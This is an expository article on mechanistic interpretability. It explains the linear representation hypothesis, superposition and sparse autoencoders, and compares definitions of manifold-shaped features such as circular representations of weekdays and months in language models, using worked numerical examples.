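# Manifold-structured features in neural networks and their detection from weights

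## Directions, manifolds and weights: the background

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of this research concerns where and in what form the network represents information. Most researchers have worked on the assumption that each piece of information has its own direction in the space of the network's internal states. Some kinds of information, however, seem better described by a manifold, such as a curve or surface, on which the possible values lie. Researchers usually look for manifolds by running the network on many inputs and examining its internal states. More recently, some researchers have looked for them in the network's weights, the numbers learned in training and fixed afterward.

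### Activations and features

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, using weights that are the same for every text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and it varies with the text. An activation vector of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, where d is often in the thousands.

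A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the day of the week that a text mentions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which might return 1 for a question and 0 for anything else. Such a function exists whether or not any model computes it, so which features a given network represents is an empirical question. The word has no more precise definition that is generally agreed on. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting every function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a network has discovered but humans have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network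 would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A neuron is one of the d coordinates of activation space. Some neurons in vision models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The natural next candidate for representing a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed vector in activation space that may involve every coordinate. The feature's strength would be the length along that vector.

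The best-known evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one fixed step led from male to female. This result is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of this type but less than 30% on a larger benchmark. The way networks compute also gives a reason to expect features to lie along directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. The next layer can therefore read a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, while Elhage and colleagues expect most other formats to be inefficient because a network would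 need several layers to decode them.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from these cases. It is the claim that an activation is a sparse weighted sum of feature directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is the text, f(x) is its activation, each a is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of one feature. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The features for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory would be active, and almost all other features would be inactive.

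Suppose that activation space has two dimensions, that the direction for "mentions cats" is (1, 0) and that the direction for "happy in tone" is (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happiness strength of 1 has the activation 2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) = (3, 1). Multiplying the activation entry by entry with a probe vector and adding the products recovers a strength. The probe (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2 for cats, and the probe (0, 1) gives 1 for happiness. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to separate two claims that are often treated as one: linear representation, the claim that the activation is a sum of directions, and linear accessibility, the claim that a probe can recover each strength. The example shows that the best probe for a feature need not point along the feature's own direction.

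*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. The strong form covers all features, so one counterexample would refute it, such as the circle on which some language models seem to place the days of the week. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues doubt that such a loose claim should be called a hypothesis. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a more exact version, based on pairs of words that differ in one concept. The differences within the pairs should share a subspace, a linear probe should measure the concept, and adding a vector should change it. They showed how a suitable inner product unifies these three conditions, but the proof applies only to a model's last layer.

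One test could have counted against the hypothesis. Researchers had trained a small language model on move sequences from the board game Othello, and linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy on its activations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then trained probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. According to Lee and colleagues, these reached 99% at a middle layer. This is good evidence for linearity in that model, but it also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a failed linear probe can always mean that the experimenter picked the wrong features. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that use the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial share of the work they classify assumes the hypothesis without testing it.

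### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network can store three features in a two-dimensional space, even though only two directions there can be perpendicular to each other. For example, the features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.866) and the outputs after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature is recovered at half strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel and every output is 0. The arrangement therefore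 works well only if the features seldom occur together.

Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition, and the false readings are called interference. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The pentagon's corners lie on a circle, but position around that circle doesn't represent a quantity.

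The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into n dimensions grows exponentially with n. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to recover every feature's strength to within a fixed error. Because this bound grows only logarithmically with m, a few thousand dimensions could plausibly hold a very large number of features.

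Superposition makes the directions hard to find, because there are too many of them to line up with the coordinates. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network used to find them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths, z = ReLU(Wx + b), most of which are zero, and its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds the results. For example, suppose the dictionary is the triangle, the encoder uses the same directions, and b = 0. The activation (−1, 1.732) then has inner products −1, 2 and −1 with the three directions. The ReLU turns these into (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2(−0.5, 0.866) = (−1, 1.732).

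The dictionary isn't known beforehand, so researchers have to learn it. They freeze the language model, collect its activations on a large body of text, and adjust the SAE to reduce both the squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction and a penalty on the number or size of the active strengths. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that they had tried this on artificial data with known features and recovered the directions almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had more success, with dictionary entries that were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Dictionaries have since become large, and Peng and colleagues trained some with 512 to 131,072 entries.

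The decoder can only add up directions, so good reconstruction does not by itself show that the features were directions to begin with.

### Lines, circles and spheres

A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions it spans in the surrounding space. For a straight line, both are one. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since a single angle t fixes the point (cos t, sin t), but it spans two dimensions. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension two (latitude and longitude) and spans three. The curve (cos t, sin t, 0.3 cos 3t) is a circle with a ripple in it, like the rim of a crown. It spans three dimensions, but one angle still fixes each point. Adding ripples of other frequencies in new dimensions would raise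 the embedding dimension and leave the intrinsic dimension at one.

A manifold feature is one whose values lie along such a shape, with each position on the shape corresponding to a value. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds, where each manifold lies in its own flat subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray from the origin. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also warn that the word "manifold" is partly aspirational, because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

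A method based on directions can miss a circle entirely or break it into pieces. Someone who inspects the pieces one at a time will then find a detector for each short arc, but no circle. Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing a single piece to move an activation along the curve may also push it off the curve. More generally, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that a method with a fixed geometry tends to return that geometry whatever the data contain.

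### Quadratic forms

Detecting a curved shape requires a curved function, and the simplest is a quadratic form. In two variables it is q(x, y) = ax² + 2bxy + cy². In matrix notation this is v^T Q v, where v is the vector (x, y) and Q is the symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c). Q can always be chosen to be symmetric, because a matrix and its symmetric part give the same quadratic form.

An eigenvector of Q is a vector that Q only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If u and v are the coordinates along two of them, with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, the mixed term disappears and q = λ₁u² + λ₂v². The eigenvalues then determine the shape. In the three examples below, u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, and the level set is the set of points where q = 1.

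| Rows of Q | q(x, y) | Eigenvalues | q in eigenvector coordinates | Level set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 2x² + 2xy + 2y² | 3 and 1 | 3u² + v² | Ellipse |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) | x² + 4xy + y² | 3 and −1 | 3u² − v² | Hyperbola |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | x² + 2xy + y² | 2 and 0 | 2u² | Two parallel lines |

Two positive eigenvalues give an ellipse, and two eigenvalues of opposite sign give a hyperbola. The matrix in the last row has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, and for a symmetric matrix it equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues. A form of rank one depends only on a vector's squared length along one direction.

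In a space of thousands of dimensions, a quadratic form of rank two with positive eigenvalues defines an ellipse in one plane and doesn't constrain the other dimensions. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the ellipse is a circle, and any two perpendicular vectors in the plane can serve as eigenvectors, so only the plane (the eigenspace) is uniquely determined. Dooms and colleagues therefore match a circle with rank two and a sphere with rank three.

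The algebra limits any claim about detection in two ways. First, a quadratic form gives the same value for a vector and its negative. Second, a level set is a property of the function, so an elliptical level set does not guarantee that any activations lie on it.

### Model weights and instrument weights

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network's parameters as an algorithm found by training, and its activations as what that algorithm produces when given data. Activation-based methods, such as SAEs, run the network on a collection of inputs and look for structure in the resulting vectors. Weight-based methods examine the parameters. The purest kind is static analysis, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes as using no forward or backward passes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares a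 task of this kind to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

Reading a network's weights without data is attractive because any sample of inputs may leave out the ones that matter. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty of doing so to ReLUs and similar operations. Whether a ReLU passes a signal on depends on the input, so no simple formula in the weights describes how input features combine. They use bilinear layers instead, which multiply the outputs of two linear maps, so each output is a quadratic form in the input. Some methods that work on parameters still use data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses methods that split a network's parameters into simple components and then explain its behaviour by the parameters in use on each datapoint.

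It can also be unclear which network's weights an analysis uses. Dooms and colleagues describe their geometric analysis as using weights alone, but the weights belong to an autoencoder they trained on the activations of Qwen 3.5, a language model. Their description is correct in the sense that the eigenvectors of their quadratic forms can be computed from stored coefficients without a forward pass. The parameters of the network under study are model weights, while those of a second network trained on its activations are better described as instrument weights, because data have already shaped them before the analysis begins.

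"Detected from weights" can therefore support a conclusion about the model's computation or one about its activations. A quadratic form in the model weights shows how a layer responds to any input, including inputs that never occur, but not whether real activations ever trace the matching shape. A form in the instrument weights is evidence about where activations lie, at least on the texts used to fit the instrument. This evidence depends on those texts and on the shapes the instrument can express, and it does not establish that the model uses the shapes detected.

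Some studies use both weights and data. Pearce and colleagues analyzed a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. They first used data to fit sparse dictionaries around one of its bilinear layers, then used the layer's weights to work out how the dictionary entries interact.

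## What makes a feature a manifold rather than a direction

Suppose a network's activations for the seven days of the week form seven clusters around a circle. Researchers could describe this as a single feature whose values lie on the circle or as seven features, each with its own direction. Both descriptions fit the points, so the choice depends on the definition of a manifold feature. Published definitions agree on the clear cases but disagree on some ordinary ones, including latitude and longitude.

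### Features that add and scale

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis conflates two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers mathematical linearity the much deeper idea and uses "linear" only for that. Linearity in this sense requires that the activation for several features is the sum of the vectors for each ("composition as addition"), and that a stronger feature has a longer vector pointing the same way ("intensity as scaling").

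A feature can meet both conditions and have more than one dimension. For example, suppose a model represents the day of the week as an angle t in a plane, and formality of tone as a direction perpendicular to that plane. A text that mentions day t with intensity r, in a tone of formality s, has the activation (r cos t, r sin t, s). The two features add without interfering, and changing r changes the length of the day vector but not its angle. The day feature is therefore linear in Olah's sense, although it has two dimensions.

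The conditions restrict which shapes are possible. A feature can add cleanly to others if its subspace is perpendicular to theirs, or nearly so under superposition, though Olah notes that this isn't strictly necessary. The scaling condition is more restrictive. Every point on the shape must generate a ray from zero (or from a fixed offset) along which the intensity varies but the meaning doesn't, so meaning can change only with the angle. If a network placed the years 1900 to 1999 at increasing distances along a single ray, lengthening the vector for 1910 would change the year instead of strengthening the mention of it. This representation fails the scaling condition unless one treats the year itself as an intensity.

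On this view, a manifold feature is a continuous family of one-dimensional features, one for each ray. Olah thinks one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional features that form a basis for it. He suggests continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. For example, if a network represents midnight on Tuesday between its representations of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature.

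Olah also considered a third condition, that features be linearly accessible up to some noise. One-dimensional features with well-separated directions meet it automatically, but neighbouring points on a curve don't, because their vectors are nearly parallel, so a probe for Tuesday will also respond to Wednesday. He left the condition out because he was unsure how to formulate it. It would be a substantial addition, since Garg and colleagues proved that recovering m features linearly, with k active at once, needs on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, more than general methods need.

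### Features that cannot be split

Olah's conditions describe how a feature combines with others. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, look instead at how a feature's values are distributed. They define a feature as a function f from some of the possible inputs to vectors of d numbers, and call the feature active on those inputs. Over a large body of text, these vectors form a cloud of points with some probability distribution p. The feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into two groups, a and b, for which at least one of these conditions holds:

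- The distribution is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The term δ(b) puts all its weight on b = 0, so a fraction w of the cloud lies in a space of lower dimension and the rest lies outside it.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as a separable example, because the two often occur together but don't describe one indivisible thing. Their example of a mixture is a dog's breed when each breed has its own axis and only one coordinate is nonzero at a time.

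Real activations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing a tells one about b, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

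In two dimensions, the mixture index is the largest share of the points that a straight strip can cover. The strip's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in their tests. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For a two-dimensional cloud, Engels and colleagues compute the separability index by estimating the mutual information at 1,000 angles, and they search for the best strip by gradient descent. For clouds with more dimensions, they average the scores over several planes chosen by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most.

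The mixture index doesn't sharply separate mixtures from other features. For points spread evenly around a perfect circle, the strip that covers the most points runs just inside the rim and contains about 22% of them. For seven equal clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through two corners covers 2/7 of the points, or 29%. On artificial point clouds, Engels and colleagues take 18% as a sign that a feature is probably not a mixture and 26% as a sign that it probably is. By that standard, weekdays arranged in a perfect heptagon would look like a mixture. They acknowledge that the degree of reducibility they measure may be subjective.

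### Features as metric spaces

Neither approach explains why a network's points should lie in a circle instead of some other arrangement. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from the concept and defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. If the feature is the year, the set might be the numbers from 1900 to 1999, and the distance between two years is their difference. If the feature is the date, the set is a circle of 365 days, with distance measured the shorter way round. A feature that is only present or absent has a set with one element.

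They write an activation as a sum of terms ρv, one for each feature present in the text. Here ρ is the feature's intensity and v is a unit vector in the feature's own subspace. Intensity scales the vector, as in Olah's account, and the feature's value determines v. Two hypotheses then connect values with vectors.

Under the continuous correspondence hypothesis, a continuous, one-to-one map φ takes each value z to its vector v = φ(z). Modell and colleagues also assume that the set of values is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. The inverse map is then continuous too, so the set of vectors has the same topology as the set of values. An interval becomes a curve with two ends, a circle becomes a closed loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. Continuity doesn't preserve lengths, so the loop may be stretched in some places and bent in others.

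The other hypothesis concerns distance. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Modell and colleagues assume that for nearby values z and z′ at distance d,

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero and is the same everywhere on the feature. From this they prove that the length of any path on the manifold equals √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path between values. The reason is short. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. For a tiny step, s is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. A path is a chain of tiny steps, and each of them grows by the same factor. Distances along the manifold therefore match distances between values up to a choice of unit,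 a relation called isometry.

Lengths measured along a shape are part of its intrinsic geometry, which bending does not change. A flat sheet keeps the same intrinsic geometry when it is rolled into a spiral. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) argues that intrinsic geometry is more informative about a network's computations than how a shape sits in the surrounding space.

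Modell and colleagues tested their hypotheses on three examples: years of the twentieth century, names of colours, and dates of the year. For the years, they took activations from layer 7 of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to separate the year from everything else in the activation. For the colours and dates, they used a newer OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers.

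They first checked whether the years lie in order along the curve. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links from the average point for 1900. The rank correlation between a year and its position on this route was above 0.99 by one standard measure and 0.97 by another, so the years are in almost perfect order.

Isometry was harder to establish. The test failed when distance was the ordinary difference between years, because recent years were too far apart on the curve. Modell and colleagues then measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year they give for GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910, and distances between years had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The correlation was 0.97 for dates on a circle,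 but isometry was only weakly plausible for colours on a wheel of hues.

The correlation of 0.99 for years is weaker evidence than it looks. Any curve of finite length is isometric to some interval, because we can define the distance between two values as the length of curve between their points. The fit is informative only because the logarithmic formula is simple and makes sense for a model trained on text up to a certain date. Modell and colleagues adopted the formula after the plain difference had failed. A model from another year would be a more independent test, because the constant 2019 should change with the release date.

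They acknowledge other difficulties. The colours and dates looked isometric only after projection onto a few principal components, and the omitted components often had clear structure too. A single false link between neighbours can create a shortcut across a fold and badly distort the estimated distances, so researchers often have to prune the links by hand. The method also needs an initial metric, and it's hard to know which would be right for emotions. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) later introduced another method that begins with a hypothesis about the shape.

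### The same angle in two and four dimensions

Why would a network bend a curve through more dimensions than its topology needs? A circle with a second frequency shows what changes. Let t be a day's position in the weekly cycle, with neighbouring days 2π/7 apart, or about 51 degrees. The plain circle and the richer curve are

φ₁(t) = (cos t, sin t)

φ₂(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t).

The intrinsic dimension stays at one, but the embedding dimension rises from two to four because none of the four functions is a weighted sum of the others.

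Two days separated by an angle Δ have cosine similarity cos Δ on the plain circle. On the richer curve, every vector has length √2, and the similarity is (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2. For neighbouring days, this is (0.62 − 0.22)/2 = 0.20, compared with 0.62 on the plain circle. The table also gives the other pairs and adds a curve with a third frequency, which spans six dimensions.

| Days apart | One frequency | Two frequencies | Three frequencies |
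|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

The example also illustrates the theorem about lengths. For small Δ, the similarity is about 1 − Δ²/2 with one frequency and 1 − 5Δ²/4 with two. The factor √(−2g′(0)) is therefore 1 for the one-frequency circle and √2.5, or about 1.58, for the two-frequency curve. With the vectors scaled to length one, the circle is about 6.28 long and the two-frequency curve about 9.93.

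Adding a second frequency makes the days easier for the network to tell apart. A probe along Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Tuesday on the plain circle. With two frequencies and vectors of the same length, the value for Tuesday drops to 0.20 while Monday's stays at 1. The gap grows from 0.38 to 0.80, so it takes about twice as much interference to confuse the two days.

The network can also compute more functions of t with a single linear step. On the plain circle, every linear readout has the form A cos(t − t₀) + c, so its values at opposite points add up to 2c. Suppose t is the time of year, with the solstices opposite each other and the equinoxes midway between them. No linear readout of the plain circle can be high at both solstices and low at both equinoxes, because the two pairs must have the same sum. The function cos 2t does this, and it is a coordinate of φ₂. Modell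 and colleagues make the same point with polynomials. In their construction, a curve needs up to p + 2 dimensions for linear readouts to obtain every polynomial of order p in z, though z is a single number.

The two curves have the same intrinsic geometry apart from their overall size, but the next layer can read different functions from them, which counts against always giving intrinsic geometry priority. Olah likewise warns against treating the later principal components as noise when the first few show a clean shape, because the later ones may be essential to the distances between points. Modell and colleagues found an example in Mistral 7B, an openly available language model. Its representations of days and months look like flat circles in the first two components, but they also rise and fall along the third.

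One disadvantage of multidimensional features is that they take up more space. Engels and colleagues extended the superposition hypothesis to features that each occupy a small subspace, with every pair of subspaces nearly perpendicular. They proved that a d-dimensional activation space has room for at least (1/n) exp(C d δ²/n²) subspaces of dimension n, where δ is the largest permitted overlap and C is a constant. Going from n = 2 to n = 4 divides the exponent by four, so a space guaranteed to hold 100 million planes is guaranteed to hold only about 30 four-dimensional subspaces. This figure is pessimistic because the formula is a lower bound, their upper bound is exponentially larger, and both assume that every feature has as many dimensions as the largest one. If the lower bound is close to the truth, networks are under strong pressure to keep features in as few dimensions as possible.

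The extra frequency also makes it harder to detect slow variations around the week, which the network could already read. At a fixed vector length, the part of the signal along cos t and sin t shrinks by a factor of √2, while the noise stays the same. Days three apart also become more similar than days two apart, so similarity is no longer a reliable guide to distance between days that are far apart. This is compatible with the theory of Modell and colleagues, whose assumption that similarity falls with distance covers only nearby values. They saw a similar reversal at large distances among the dates of the year.

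How finely a network has to distinguish positions may also affect whether it uses a curve at all. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah and Josh Batson described a toy network that had to compress and rebuild many features spaced evenly around a circle. Each example had a random angle θ and strength m, and the feature at angle φ took the value m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) when φ was within ℓπ/2 of θ, and zero otherwise. A smaller ℓ therefore required the network to resolve finer differences. As they varied ℓ, they saw what they called "emergent discretization", in which the network represents a continuous property with separate units. Real vision models similarly represent the orientation of a curve with about ten neurons, each tuned to its own range of orientations. Olah and Batson described the results as extremely preliminary and suspected that the discretization at the smallest scale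 was a failure of training.

### Functions over a manifold

In all of the definitions so far, a text picks out one point on the shape, but some texts don't. Given the sentence "The festival falls on one of the solstices", for example, a network may need to represent how likely every date is. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call this type of feature a feature field. Its value for a given input is a function over a manifold, such as a probability for each date or an estimate of how good each position in a maze is.

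Yocum and colleagues detect feature fields with linear field probes. A linear field probe has a vector w(z) for each point z of the underlying space, rather than a single probe vector. An activation x then represents the function whose value at each z is w(z)·x. The vectors w(z) trace a copy of the underlying space inside activation space, and Yocum and colleagues proved that the geometry of this copy completely determines which functions a network can represent linearly.

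The two curves above show why. If the probe vectors are w(t) = (cos t, sin t), every activation produces a function with one peak and a trough directly opposite, so no activation represents the ambiguous festival well. With w(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), the activation (0, 0, 1, 0) produces cos 2t, which peaks at both solstices, as the festival requires. A later step turns these values into probabilities by making them positive and normalizing them.

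Researchers can only fit probes at a finite number of points. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes probes for activations that correspond to Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes varied smoothly with the mean, and the paper concludes that the model represents these distributions linearly as a feature field. According to *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, probes that tile a manifold should separate the values well at all layers and vary smoothly with the feature. Researchers should also be able to interpolate between neighbouring probes, and a probe should transfer only to nearby values. These checks are useful, but the researcher chooses the underlying space in advance, so a feature field presupposes a manifold and doesn't help to decide whether a given set of activations forms one.

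### Hard cases

The other three definitions do classify sets of activations. The table shows how each one classifies five cases where the right answer is not obvious.

| Case | Addition, scaling and continuity | Irreducibility | Continuous correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven isolated points on a circle | Only if intermediate values lie between them | Unclear | As seven points, not as a circle |
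| Flat plane of two independent features | No, two directions | No, separable | Yes, if the plane misses the origin |
| Cone of varying intensity | Yes | Yes | Yes, a circle with an intensity |
| Clusters with no order | No, one direction each | No, a mixture | As separate points only |
| Two mutually exclusive directions | No, two directions | No, a mixture | As two points only |

Seven isolated points on a circle are not separable, because independent coordinates would put them on a rectangular grid, and seven points form a grid only if they all lie in one row. They are a mixture under the formula Engels and colleagues give, since a line through any corner of the heptagon contains a seventh of the points and misses most of the others. But Engels and colleagues also describe a mixture as two parts that are never active together. The seven points don't fit that description, because they would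 all have to lie on two perpendicular lines, and two lines meet a circle in at most four points.

The theory of Modell and colleagues does little to constrain the seven points for the days of the week on their own. Its first hypothesis would hold even if the days were in a random order, because any one-to-one matching between seven separate values and seven separate points is continuous. The second restricts only distances below some limit, which may be smaller than the gap between neighbouring days. As Olah suggested, the deciding factor is whether anything lies between the points. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" do fall between them in Mistral 7B.

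The definitions conflict most clearly over a flat plane with two independent coordinates, such as latitude and longitude. Olah's scaling condition rules it out as a single feature, because the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the same ray but stand for different places. One can still treat it as two one-dimensional features that add. Engels and colleagues also count two features, because the coordinates are independent. Modell and colleagues can accept it as one feature whose metric space is a map, provided that the plane doesn't pass through the origin. If it did, (1, 1) and (2, 2) would scale to the same unit vector, and the correspondence would not be one-to-one.

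Irreducibility also depends on the input texts. If a corpus mentioned places only in Chile and Russia, one could infer a great deal about a place's longitude from its latitude, and the same plane in the same network would no longer be separable. Irreducibility is therefore a property of a network together with a distribution of inputs, and researchers who report it should say which inputs they used.

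A cone arises when a feature has both a position on a circle and a variable intensity, as in r(cos t, sin t, 1), where r is the intensity and t the position. Engels and colleagues found roughly this shape in their data. The cone meets Olah's conditions exactly, since each ray from its tip has a fixed meaning. Modell and colleagues divide out the length, which leaves a circle. Under irreducibility the cone counts as one three-dimensional feature, even if r and t are independent, because the definition allows only rotations and shifts, which can't separate a radius from an angle.

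The points on a flattened cone can count as one feature or two, depending on the definition. Let the activation be r(cos t, sin t), with t uniform and r drawn from a Rayleigh distribution (the distribution of the distance from the centre when two coordinates are independent Gaussians of equal variance). The cloud is then exactly a two-dimensional Gaussian. Engels and colleagues would call it separable and count two features, but under the conditions of Olah or of Modell and colleagues it may be a single circular feature with varying intensity. Deciding between these descriptions requires knowing what the angle and the radius mean, which can't be determined from the points alone.

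A continuous cycle can be hard to tell apart from clusters with no order, such as dog breeds at equal distances from one another. On the three-frequency curve, the seven weekdays all have a similarity of −1/6 to each other, exactly as seven unordered clusters would if they were as far apart as possible. A weekly cycle and an unordered list can therefore have identical representations at the seven named days and differ only at the times in between. A flat slice through the full space can contain six of the seven points, so the mixture index rises to 6/7, compared with 4/7 for two frequencies and 2/7 for one. In practice, Engels and colleagues use averages over planes, which can hide this rise.

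Two mutually exclusive directions, such as one for Arabic text and one for Korean text, are the clearest example of a mixture. If each language accounts for half of the active inputs, a line along either direction contains half of the points. Under Olah's conditions, these are also two ordinary features. The hypotheses of Modell and colleagues allow both two features with one value each and one feature, "language", with two values, without favoring either description.

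Engels and colleagues also considered a definition that, unlike these, depends on how the network uses the shape. It applies to a set of prompts that differ in, say, the day they mention, and to a subspace of the activations at some layer. The subspace is a representation space if replacing an activation's component in that subspace with the component from another prompt always changes the network's answer to the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if no one-dimensional subspace passes this test. This definition would exclude a circle that the network never uses. They didn't adopt it as their main definition because it requires a chosen task and set of prompts, and they wanted a method that could search for features without either.

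## Evidence that language models hold and use curved features

A network can contain a curved feature without using it. For example, GPT-2 places the days of the week around a circle, but it gets only 8 of 49 simple weekday sums right, about as many as it would by guessing. The evidence therefore has to support three separate claims. The shape is present if the activations for different values lie along it in order. The value can be read out if a probe recovers it from the activation. The model uses the shape if moving an activation along it changes the output to match the new position.

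### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found these circles in 2024 by searching the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that an SAE would cover a circle with many directions, each representing a short arc. With only two directions, both would have to be active for nearly every point, and training penalizes each active direction. Directions for neighbouring arcs are nearly parallel, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should put the directions for one circle into one cluster.

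A GPT-2 dictionary was divided into 1,000 clusters, and the activations were rebuilt from each cluster alone and plotted on pairs of principal components. The days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. The circles usually lay in the second and third components because the first measured intensity. The same method found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

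To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday prompts and 143 month prompts correctly. Both models failed when the prompt stated the problem as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

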